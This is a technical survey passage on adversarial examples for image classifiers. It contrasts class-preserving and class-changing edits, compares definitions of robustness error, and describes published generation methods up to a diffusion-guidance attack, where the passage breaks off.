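# Adversarial Images That Change the True Class and Adversarial Images That Keep It

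## Editing an image: when the true class changes and when it does not

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, or generated from scratch, to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. In the familiar case, the true class stays the same. For example, a slight change to the pixels of a horse photograph makes the classifier label it a dog, although it still shows a horse. This happens because the classifier's output depends on details that are irrelevant to the class. In a less familiar case, the edit changes the true class by replacing the horse with something else, but the classifier still labels the picture "horse". The classifier has the opposite problem here, as its output fails to reflect details that determine the class.

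### Classifiers, true classes and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. Most are neural networks trained on labelled examples. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, also has ten, including airplane, cat, horse and ship, and the usual version of ImageNet has 1,000. The network computes a score for every class, converts the scores into probabilities, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Most classifiers have no "none of these" class, so they assign one of the listed classes even to a picture of random noise.

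Researchers judge predictions against a standard they call the oracle, which in practice is the agreed judgement of people who look at the image. An image's true class is the class the oracle assigns to it after any edit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) also allows the oracle to put an image in a "garbage class" when it shows none of the task's classes, such as a scribble in a task about digits. No prediction is right for such an invalid image.

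*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. It credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that small changes easily fool deep neural networks. In a typical image attack, people still recognise the original class in the altered picture. The definition doesn't require this, so an edit that changes the true class can also satisfy it.

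### Norm bounds and adversarial training

Asking people about every altered image is slow and expensive, so most research limits the size of the edit instead. This limit is called a norm bound and written ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images (the square root of the summed squared changes). The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 under ℓ∞. Computers usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit allows each value to change by at most 8.

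A norm bound is useful only if every image inside it still shows the original class. Most images do, but there are exceptions even at a bound of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 classifier. From this small study, they estimated that roughly 10% of the adversarial images no longer fitted their original label. For example, people who saw an altered image of a horse disagreed with the label "horse".

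Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, relies on the same assumption. In each training step, the program first searches within the bound for the change δ that most increases the classifier's loss, which measures how badly the prediction for the altered image x + δ matches the label y. The search commonly takes ten small moves, each in the direction that raises the loss, and the program brings the image back within the bound whenever a pixel exceeds it. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. Because y is still the label of the original image, the network learns a wrong answer if δ has changed what the picture shows.

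Networks trained this way are harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 of them with undefended networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the 8/255 limit correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks. The best undefended model correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered images. Across four combinations of dataset and norm bound, the average loss in accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points relative to undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

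### Generative models and latent space

Some edits come from a generative model, a program that learns from a collection of images to produce similar ones. Common types include generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. Many generative models build each image from a compact list of numbers, called latent variables, and the set of all such lists is the model's latent space. Moving a short way through that space can alter a whole feature of the image, such as the slant of a digit or the colour of a car, and moving further can change the image's class.

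Pixel noise rarely turns a legible 3 into a legible 8, so Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, worked in latent space. They adjusted the latent variables until the generative model produced a different digit or face, while keeping the classifier's output unchanged. An image made this way need not stay within any norm bound. If it fools the classifier, it is an unrestricted adversarial example.

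### The four outcomes of an edit

Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly and someone then edits it. The edit may or may not change the true class, and it may or may not change the prediction, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True class stays the same** | Correct stability | Sensitivity error |
| **True class changes** | Invariance error | Both change: correct if the new prediction matches the new true class, otherwise an error |

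If someone thickens the stroke of a handwritten 3 and the classifier still labels it 3, that is correct stability, which the classifier should also show under most everyday variation in handwriting, lighting or camera angle. If it labels the thicker 3 as an 8, it has made a sensitivity error. If the edit instead turns the 3 into a 5, the correct label becomes 5, and a classifier that still labels the image 3 has made an invariance error. Labeling it 8, which matches neither the old digit nor the new one, is also an error, although published definitions differ on whether to group it with sensitivity errors.

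The table applies only when the classifier labeled the original image correctly. If it had labeled the original 3 as a 5, an edit that turned the image into a true 5 would have left the prediction unchanged and made it correct. Tramèr and colleagues therefore define both errors only for images that the classifier labels correctly before the edit.

The cells describe edits rather than finished images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that a misread image can be an example of either error, depending on the image it came from. An 8 that the classifier labels 3 is a sensitivity error if the edit began with a correctly labelled 8, and an invariance error if it began with a 3.

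A toy example from Tang and colleagues shows how one classifier can make two kinds of error. Objects have three measurable features, and people use features 1 and 2 to tell two classes apart. In the training data, features 1 and 3 happen to separate the classes just as well, and the classifier learns to use those instead. Changing feature 3 can then flip its prediction when people see no change in class, which is a sensitivity error. Changing feature 2 can change the class people see without changing the prediction, which is an invariance error. The classifier has both weaknesses even though it scores 100% on the training data, and removing its reliance on feature 3 would not by itself make it use feature 2.

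Measuring sensitivity errors alone can also reward a useless classifier. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. No edit can change its answer, so it never makes a sensitivity error. But it makes an invariance error every time an edit turns a correctly labelled image into one of another class.

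Some edits fall outside the table because they leave nothing to recognise. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the usual norm bound, requiring each edit to exceed a set size while the prediction stayed the same. CIFAR-10 photographs became coloured noise, yet the attacked classifier kept the original labels at almost full confidence. A separately trained classifier, used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the heavily altered pictures. A pilot with five people also found a gap, but it was too small a study to establish the gap's size. Borji describes the retained prediction as correct, measured against the original label. However, if people can no longer assign the picture to any class, the image is invalid. It is not an invariance error as Tramèr and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the edited picture to have a new class.

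### Two examples: a digit and a minibus

Tramèr and colleagues gave the standard illustration of an invariance error by changing 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image of a 3, which turned it into a 5. Classifiers with too much built-in stability still labelled it a 3. The researchers then tested several classifiers on a larger set of altered digits that human raters had assigned to a new class. Every classifier defended against small perturbations matched the raters' labels less often than an undefended one did.

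Recolouring a photograph can produce the opposite failure. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) shifted the colours of CIFAR-10 photographs until a classifier failed, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) gives a concrete example, although it aimed to add realistic colour to black-and-white photographs, not to attack a classifier. Its colouring program often painted minibuses yellow, and an image classifier then labelled them "school bus", a mistake it had not made with the original colours.

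Repainting the minibus alters a large area of the photograph, but the vehicle is still the same. The edit to the 3 changes less than 3% of the pixels and produces a different digit. A limit on how many pixels may change would therefore allow the edit that changes the true class and could easily exclude the one that keeps it.

The minibus is a less clear case than a green horse, which is still a horse. *Colorful Image Colorization* counts "school bus" as a mistake because the original photograph belonged to the minibus class. But yellow paint is almost part of what makes a school bus recognisable, at least in North America, and someone who saw only the recoloured picture might well call it a school bus too. If so, the true class changed along with the prediction, and the classifier was right. Only human judgement of the edited picture can settle which class it belongs to.

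Colour still misleads newer kinds of classifier. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested a version of CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to written descriptions, on 37 classes of fruit. Its accuracy was 81.02% on the standard test images and 51.25% on pictures found by searching the web for fruit in various colours, such as "purple lemon". The web pictures were different photographs, not recoloured copies of the test images, so other differences between the two sets may explain some of the 30-point fall.

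### What researchers mean by "semantic"

Researchers coined the names for these errors within a short period, and the names are not very consistent with one another. Hosseini and Poovendran introduced "semantic adversarial example" for an image that may look very different from the original but still represents the same object. They explicitly excluded natural-looking generated images that might belong to another class. Their term therefore describes a sensitivity error produced by a visible edit.

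Tang and colleagues took the names "Type I" and "Type II" from statistics. If the original class counts as the positive one, an altered 3 that the classifier no longer labels 3 is a false negative, or Type II error, and an 8 that it labels 3 is a false positive, or Type I error. A "Type I attack" changes the content and keeps the prediction, while the much older and better-known attack is called Type II. Jacobsen and colleagues called content changes that the classifier misses "invariance-based" and the better-known attack "perturbation-based". Tramèr and colleagues later used "sensitivity-based" for the latter, which is clearer because both kinds of attack perturb an image.

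The main difficulty is that researchers use the word "semantic" differently. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) call a change to an image semantic if it changes the oracle's answer and a nuisance if it does not. Recolouring a horse is a nuisance change under their definition, but Hosseini and Poovendran would call the resulting image a semantic adversarial example if it fooled the classifier.

Later work did not settle on either meaning of "semantic". *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) uses "semantic perturbation" for rotation and for adjustments of hue, saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast. Tramèr and colleagues use the same phrase for replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. *ColorFool* (2019) uses "semantic" for the image regions that the attack recolours, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*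 (2019) uses it for large but natural-looking changes of colour. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020) applies it to changes in particular latent variables.

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses "semantic" for changes to specific attributes of an image, and tests its method on photographs of faces. Whether such a change alters the true class depends on the task. Adding glasses to a face keeps the class if the task is to tell whether the person is smiling, but changes it if the task is to tell whether the person wears glasses. The edit can be called a "semantic change" in both tasks, so the term doesn't indicate whether the classifier should change its answer.

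*Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019) uses a clearer phrase, because "preserving" indicates that the meaning should survive. Naming the class removes the remaining doubt. An edit is class-preserving if the oracle still assigns the original class, however visible the change, and class-changing if it assigns a different one.

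## Definitions of error when the true class can change

Researchers count a classifier's errors on edited images by comparing its answers with reference answers, but they don't all use the same reference. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, identified three definitions of error in the literature. All three give the same result when the classifier labelled the original image correctly and the edit kept the true class, but they can give different results when the edit changed it.

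### Three ways to count an error

Let f be the classifier, c the function that gives an image's true class, x the original image and x' the edited one. Then f(x') is the prediction for the edited image, and c(x') is the class that people would assign to it.

| Definition | An error occurs when | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x') ≠ f(x) | None |
| Corrupted instance | f(x') ≠ c(x) | The true class of the original image |
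| Error region | f(x') ≠ c(x') | The true class of the edited image |

Prediction change measures only stability. Anyone who can run the classifier can check it, even on unlabelled photographs. But as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, a classifier that always gives the same answer can score well on this measure, as it can on a count of sensitivity errors alone.

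The corrupted-instance definition treats x' as a damaged copy of x, and the classifier's job is to recover the class of x. This goal makes sense for a photograph with sensor noise, but less sense when someone has changed an image of a 3 into a 5.

The error region is the set of all inputs for which the classifier's prediction differs from the true class. Under the error-region definition, an attack succeeds by moving an image into this set. This definition is closest to the everyday meaning of a mistake, and Diochnos and colleagues use it by default. Wang and colleagues call it "typically not measurable", because researchers rarely have labels for edited images, and they choose the corrupted-instance definition instead.

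The three definitions agree when two conditions hold. If the classifier labelled the original correctly (f(x) = c(x)), prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If the edit keeps the true class (c(x') = c(x)), corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity" when it holds for every x' close to x. Both conditions can be reasonable for accurate classifiers and very small edits. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) treats the three definitions as nearly equivalent in its setting.

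Learning theorists often use other names for these definitions. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the error-region version "exact in the ball", because the classifier must match the truth everywhere in the ball. The ball is the set of all edits within the bound. They call the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball", because the classifier must give a single answer throughout the ball, the class of the original.

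### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number x, and its true class is 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. A classifier uses the same kind of rule but with the wrong threshold.

| Classifier's threshold | x | x' | Prediction for x' | True class of x' | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Error | Error | Error |
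| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | Error | Error | No error |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | No error | No error | Error |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | Error | No error | No error |

Moving the input from 0.5 to 0.1 keeps the true class but crosses the classifier's threshold of 0.2. Every definition counts this sensitivity error. Moving further to −0.1 also changes the true class, so the classifier's output of 0 is now correct. Prediction change and corrupted instance still count an error because they use the original input as their reference.

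A classifier with its threshold at −0.3 still outputs 1 at −0.1. This is an invariance error, and only the error-region definition counts it. In the last row, the classifier is wrong on the original input but right on the edited one. The prediction-change definition also counts this as an error.

The definitions also rank classifiers differently. Suppose the input again starts at 0.5, and we measure how far it must move to produce an error. With a threshold of 0.2, the distance is just over 0.3 under every definition. With a threshold of −0.3, it is just over 0.8 under prediction change and corrupted instance, but just over 0.5 under error region. A perfect classifier, with its threshold at 0, never makes an error under error region, but it does under the other two definitions when the input moves more than 0.5. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the classifier with a threshold of −0.3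 therefore looks more robust than the perfect one.

### How far the measurements can differ

Diochnos and colleagues found the same effect in a standard learning problem. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and the true answer is "yes" if every bit in a hidden set is 1. The learning algorithm begins by requiring all 100 bits to be 1, then drops the requirement for any bit that is 0 in a "yes" training example.

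Suppose the hidden set has 20 bits. Only about one random string in a million is a "yes", so a sample of 7,232 strings almost never contains one, and the algorithm keeps all 100 requirements. The resulting classifier labels almost every string "no" and is almost always correct.

About half the bits in a random string are 0. To change the classifier's answer, an attacker must set all of them to 1, which takes about 50 edits, so robustness is about 50 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But the attacker needs only about ten edits, to the zeros in the hidden set, to change the true answer to "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". Error-region robustness is therefore about ten. The corrupted-instance value is five times as high because that definition does not count these invariance errors.

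The corrupted-instance definition can also be too harsh. Gourdeau and colleagues consider parity, where the true class depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any chosen bit changes the class, so a classifier that computes parity perfectly changes its answer too. If an attacker can flip one bit, this classifier fails on every input under the corrupted-instance definition but on none under the error-region definition.

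Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason, but it has its own difficulty. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data, and the true class depends on only one of them. An algorithm cannot tell which one from any amount of such data. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the two possible rules give different answers. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if the two rules are equally likely to be the true one, the algorithm's error-region risk is at least one half on average, whatever it has learned.

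*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) describes the corrupted-instance definition as the more widely used, but adopts the error-region definition because many of the inputs it considers lie close to a class boundary. Small edits near a boundary often change the true class, so the choice of definition has the largest effect there.

### Requiring the true class to stay the same

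Some researchers keep the comparison with the original class and exclude edits that change it. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, do this with a reference classifier g, which for pictures is human vision. A change δ within the norm bound is adversarial if it meets three conditions:

1. The classifier agreed with the reference on the original: f(x) = g(x).
2. The reference gives the edited image the same class: g(x + δ) = g(x).
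3. The classifier does not: f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

In the one-dimensional example, the edit from 0.5 to −0.1 fails the second condition, so the correct answer from the classifier with its threshold at 0.2 no longer counts as an error. However, the wrong answer from the classifier with its threshold at −0.3 does not count as an error either, so this definition covers only sensitivity errors.

Suggala and colleagues wanted to remove a conflict between accuracy and robustness that they regard as illusory. If two nearby inputs belong to different classes, an accurate classifier must change its answer between them, and the older definition counts that change as an error. They prove that the conflict disappears under their definition when the reference is the best possible classifier, meaning one with the lowest error rate that the randomness in the labels allows. Training for any mixture of accuracy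 and robustness then ideally produces a best possible classifier. The proof assumes unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier's form.

With the older definition, they can guarantee this only if practically no input lies within ε of an input that the reference assigns to another class. They call this the margin condition. In a simulation, they placed the data at least 1 unit from the class boundary and made 30% of the labels disagree with the best rule. Classifiers trained with ε up to 1 had an error rate of 30%, the lowest possible, but a larger ε could lead to a higher error rate.

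Later papers set similar requirements. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) requires a human observer's reading of a scan to stay the same. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also excludes edits that change the true class. If the classifier is already wrong about the original, this second paper counts an edit of size zero as adversarial, whereas Suggala and colleagues treat the case as an ordinary classification error.

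When a formula gives the true label, it is easy to state exactly which edits change that label. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), the label is a number proportional to how far the input extends in one direction, so an edit changes the label unless it is at right angles to that direction. No comparable formula exists for whether a photograph shows a horse, so image researchers must ask people or assume that small edits do not change the label.

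### Defining both kinds of error

Tramèr and colleagues first define an adversarial example broadly, as any input created by an attacker that the classifier and the oracle label differently. This definition, the error-region test, requires the oracle's label for each new image, so they replace it with two narrower ones. Both start with an image x that the classifier labels correctly and require the adversarial image x' to lie within a distance ε of x.

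- A sensitivity example changes the prediction: f(x') ≠ f(x).
- An invariance example keeps the prediction, f(x') = f(x), while the oracle assigns x' a different class from x. That class can't be the "garbage class" for unlabelable images.

The oracle doesn't appear in the formal conditions for a sensitivity example. Tramèr and colleagues state separately that the definition assumes every edit within ε keeps the true class. If someone turns a 3 into a 5 with an edit within ε and the classifier labels it 8, the image meets the formal conditions but violates the assumption. Suggala and colleagues' second condition would exclude this image.

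Excluding unlabelable images prevents an attacker from scribbling over a digit and then blaming the classifier for still answering 3.

The distance limit on invariance examples has a different purpose, which is to exclude ordinary mistakes. Without it, an attacker could start with an 8, find an unaltered 3 in the test set that the classifier labels 8, and present the 3 as an "edit" of the 8, since the prediction is the same and the true class is different. Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier definition had no such limit. According to Tramèr and colleagues, it did not need one because it required an intermediate layer of the network to keep the same output, which is stricter than requiring the same final prediction. Borji's heavily altered pictures have no maximum edit size, so they can fall outside the distance-limited definition even when they show a new class.

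Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest edit that changes the true class of x. In the one-dimensional example, it is 0.5 for the starting point. Invariance examples can't exist below ε\*(x), but above it they can occur alongside sensitivity examples, because pixel distance matches human judgement poorly and many larger edits still keep the class.

Whether an edited image is a sensitivity or an invariance example depends on the classifier. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) wanted categories that depend only on the image and the bound. They divide the edited images within ε of x into an oracle-invariant set, which keeps the class of x, and an oracle-sensitive set, which does not. A classifier should give the original class on the first set and the oracle's new label on the second. They place no requirement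 on images that the oracle can't label.

For CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues regard all edits within 8/255 as oracle-invariant. At 16/255 they find both oracle-invariant and oracle-sensitive edits, including a frog starting to look like a deer, and at 32/255 many edits change the class. They also observe that the edits an attack finds depend on the classifier under attack. When the bound is large, attacks that follow the gradients of an adversarially trained network tend to produce oracle-sensitive images, because their changes resemble features of another class. A bound that seems safe in tests on an undefended network can therefore still allow attacks on a defended network to change the true class.

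### Edits without a norm bound

Unrestricted adversarial examples have no pixel limit to suggest that the class has survived, so a definition has to refer to people directly. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human studies of such images, set three conditions:

1. People's most common label for the edited image is the same as for the original.
2. The classifier's answer differs from that label.
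3. People rate the edited image as no more modified than genuine images, within a tolerance Δ.

They also assume that the original has exactly one correct label and that the classifier predicted it. Otherwise an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image unchanged, or by making the classifier switch between two valid labels. The definition excludes images generated from scratch because they have no original to compare with.

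The first condition depends only on which label is most common. If agreement on "horse" fell from 95% to 40%, the image would still meet it as long as no other label was more common. The third condition is unrelated to class. A classifier that calls a green horse a frog makes a sensitivity error, but people would probably notice the recolouring, in which case the picture would not be an unrestricted adversarial example under this definition.

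### Why benchmarks use the original label

Most benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition because it needs no new labels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, counts an attack as successful when the prediction for the edited image differs from the label of the original. Standard test sets already include those labels, so a program can attack and score thousands of images without anyone looking at them. Under the error-region definition, people would have to label the edited images again for every classifier, since each attack produces different ones. Even those new labels would cover only the images the attack found, and *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) notes that the definition requires knowing the true class at every point within the bound.

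Comparing predictions with the original label depends on truth proximity, the assumption that every allowed edit keeps the image's true label. Croce and colleagues write that researchers typically choose the allowed edits to meet this condition. They take their limits from earlier work, including the usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for the same dataset, and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (2024) repeats both the definition and the assumption, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) also compares predictions with the original label.

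The assumption that an edited image keeps its true class is less likely to hold as the limit on edit size grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends plotting accuracy over a range of edit sizes instead of reporting it at a single limit. At the largest sizes, some edited images may no longer belong to their original class, and even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on them.

The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues shows how much these images can affect a score even at the standard CIFAR-10 limit. Their best classifier misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images, judged by the original labels. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images. The team kept an image if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They rejected the other 727 as "invalid", a term they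 use for both images with no clear object and images that clearly show a different class.

For 39% of the rejected images, most of the human raters chose the same new class as the classifier. These are real cases of the second row in the one-dimensional example, where the classifier's prediction changes with the true class but is counted as an error. Removing all 727 rejected images raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact figure is uncertain because there were few raters and they belonged to the research team.

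This correction addresses only one of the two ways the benchmark can be wrong. The raters looked at images that the classifier got wrong under attack, and Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would agree with the classifier on the other 7,371. If an edit changed the true class and the classifier kept its original answer, the benchmark counted that answer as correct. The 79.49% still includes any such invariance errors.

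## How edits that keep the class and flip the prediction are made

An unrestricted attack meant to cause a sensitivity error has no norm bound to keep the true class from changing. It needs another safeguard, such as keeping the shapes in a photograph fixed or generating the image with a model conditioned on the original class. Any of these can fail, and many papers report a success rate with no human check of what the final images show.

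The main ideas date from 2018 to 2020, and the success rates reported then apply to the classifiers of that time. Newer attacks mostly steer diffusion models, and the success rates published for them in 2025 better indicate what is possible now.

### Shifting the colours

Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack represents each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (brightness, measured as the largest of the red, green and blue components). It adds one number, δH, to every pixel's hue and another, δS, to every pixel's saturation, and leaves the value unchanged. Because every pixel shifts by the same amount, the result looks like a tinted photograph, without speckled noise.

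The program looks for the smallest saturation shift that changes the prediction. It tries up to 1,000 random combinations of hue and saturation shifts. The first changes only the hue, and later ones draw the saturation shift δS from a range that widens with each try. The program stops at the first image that the classifier labels differently. For more than 14% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the first hue shift was enough. The search needs only the classifier's predictions.

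Adversarial training against small pixel changes hardly helped. A network trained this way had 87.3% accuracy on ordinary test images but only 8.4% on colour-shifted ones. A network trained on randomly recoloured photographs had 69.1% accuracy on the colour-shifted images.

Hosseini and Poovendran rely on shape bias, the finding from psychology that people name objects by their shape more than by their colour, to keep the class unchanged. They judged the objects recognisable themselves, without independent raters. Their assumption is reasonable for frogs and trucks, but weaker for classes that colour helps to define, such as kinds of fruit. The shape can also disappear. If a red object and its green background have the same value, removing all the saturation turns both the same grey. The preference for small saturation shifts makes this unlikely but not impossible.

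### Changing named attributes

Joshi and colleagues edit a photograph through a generative model with a separate control for each of several attributes. One of their models, a Fader Network, compresses a face into a code that should contain no information about a chosen attribute, such as eyeglasses. It then rebuilds the face from that code and a number that sets how strongly the attribute appears.

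Let x be the photograph, a the list of attribute values and G(x, a) the rebuilt face. If s_t is the classifier's score for class t and y is the original class, the attack tries to push this gap below zero:

s_y(G(x, a)) − max_{t≠y} s_t(G(x, a))

The program works out how each attribute value affects the gap, then changes the values slightly to shrink it, without editing pixels directly. It rebuilds the face from the new values and repeats the process.

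The target was a classifier that labelled celebrity portraits as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. On 500 test portraits, changing only eyeglasses reduced its accuracy to 52%, changing only apparent age reduced it to 35%, and changing age, chubbiness and skin paleness together reduced it to 1%. When the same models with one or three attributes used the worst of ten random settings instead, accuracy stayed between 81% and 96%. Rebuilding a face therefore reduced accuracy only a little by itself, and most of the drop came from searching for settings that fooled the classifier.

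This method keeps the class only if the chosen attributes are irrelevant to it and the model changes nothing else. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot separate attributes perfectly, so changing one can change others. They also let two of the attacks alter a moustache, which is one of the features people use to judge whether a face is male or female. The reported accuracies compare the classifier's answers with the original labels, and nobody checked whether people would still give the edited faces those labels.

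### Searching a generator's latent space

A generative model can also produce an adversarial image without a starting photograph. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) used a generator g(z, y) that turns a list of random numbers z and a class y into a picture. During the generator's training, a second network, the auxiliary classifier, learned to identify the class of each picture, which pushed the generator to produce recognisable examples.

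The attack fixes the intended class, y_source, and searches for a z whose picture the attacked classifier f assigns to another class, y_target. It minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)). This falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the target class.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|z_i − z_i⁰| − ε, 0). This is zero while each of the m latent numbers stays within ε of its random starting value z_i⁰, and grows beyond that.
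- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)). This falls as the auxiliary classifier c becomes more confident that the picture shows the intended class.

L₁ mainly adds variety, since every search for a given class might otherwise end at the same picture. It also keeps the search near a picture that probably shows the right class. L₂ checks the class with a second classifier, which helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in all their MNIST experiments, so the class depended only on the generator and the starting point.

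To check the results, five online workers labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its true class. Workers could choose "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or fitted no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each digit against each of two classifiers with certified defences, which guarantee, for some images, that no edit within a norm bound can change the prediction. The program kept only images whose prediction differed from the intended digit, so the success rate would have been 100% if workers had not checked which digit each image showed. Workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The remaining images were not the sensitivity errors the attack was meant to produce.

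Workers recognised far fewer of the intended 1s, only 48.3% and 57.3%, probably because a 1 is a single stroke and a little extra ink can turn it into a 4 or a 7. The generator can therefore fail on about half the images in one class even when the average across classes is near 90%.

Also based on the workers' votes, the success rates against adversarially trained networks were 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on photographed house numbers and 91.1% on male and female faces. Song and colleagues then gave the confirmed MNIST images to other classifiers. An undefended network of a different design labelled 92.7% of them correctly, so most of these images exploited weaknesses specific to the attacked network.

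Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to trust the generator. The generator turns a short list of numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. Under strong assumptions, they argue that small input changes affect the generator's output less than the classifier's, so when the two disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. They prove the underlying result only for random linear functions. The overall vote is consistent with the argument, but the results for the digit 1 do not support it.

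### Changing style and noise

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used StyleGAN to get finer control over what changes. StyleGAN is a generator with two sets of internal variables. Style variables affect the larger features, and noise variables affect small random details. In a generated bedroom, the style variables in the first layers determine the camera's viewpoint, those in the middle layers determine the furniture, and those in the last layers determine the colours and materials.

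Let s be the style variables, η the noise variables, F the classifier and J its loss for a target class t. The attack repeats one or both of these updates:

s ← s − ε · sign(∇ₛ J(F(g(s, η)), t))

η ← η − δ · sign(∇_η J(F(g(s, η)), t))

Each update moves every variable a fixed distance in whichever direction makes the classifier more likely to predict the target class, t. If the attacker has no particular target, t is the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability at the start. Two to ten updates were usually enough to change the prediction, and the program stopped as soon as it changed.

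Keeping the search through a model that produces realistic images short is meant to preserve the true class. To test this, Poursaeed and colleagues collected 4,800 adversarial images of ten kinds of scene, plus cars and cats, half made by changing style and half by changing noise. Three online workers labelled each image, and the majority label matched the intended class 99.2% of the time. The rate was 98.7% for style changes and 99.7% for noise changes, which are harder to notice.

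This result is much better than the one for generated digits, but the two studies differ in several ways. Bedrooms and cats have less in common than a 1 and a 7, and a few short steps towards the least likely class will rarely produce a convincing example of it.

With only two classes, the least likely class is the one the classifier did not predict. Poursaeed and colleagues also attacked a male/female classifier, and noticed that some women's faces became more masculine and some men lost their beards. The workers did not label these faces, so the 99.2% figure does not apply to them. In some cases, the classifier's new answer may have been right.

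In a separate test, workers judged whether pictures of scenes and objects were real or computer-generated. They accepted 70.8% of the style-based images as real, compared with 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered output. This measures realism, not whether the edits kept the class, since a completely realistic portrait can still have changed class.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. An attacker can alter the unfinished image between steps without retraining the model. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) does this with a model trained on ImageNet. Let x_t be the noisy image with t steps left, y the intended class, and y_tar the wrong class that the attacker wants the classifier to predict.

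**1. Remove noise in the direction of the intended class.** The model predicts the noise twice, once with the class, ε(x_t, y), and once without it, ε(x_t). The program combines the predictions so as to exaggerate the influence of the class:

ε̃ = (1 + s_c) ε(x_t, y) − s_c ε(x_t)

The number s_c sets how strong the exaggeration is. The program subtracts a scaled ε̃ from the picture and adds a little random noise, which gives a slightly cleaner picture, x̄_{t−1}.

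**2. Push the picture towards the wrong prediction.** This is the adversarial guidance step:

x̃_{t−1} = x̄_{t−1} + σ_t² s_a ∇ log p_f(y_tar | x̄_{t−1})

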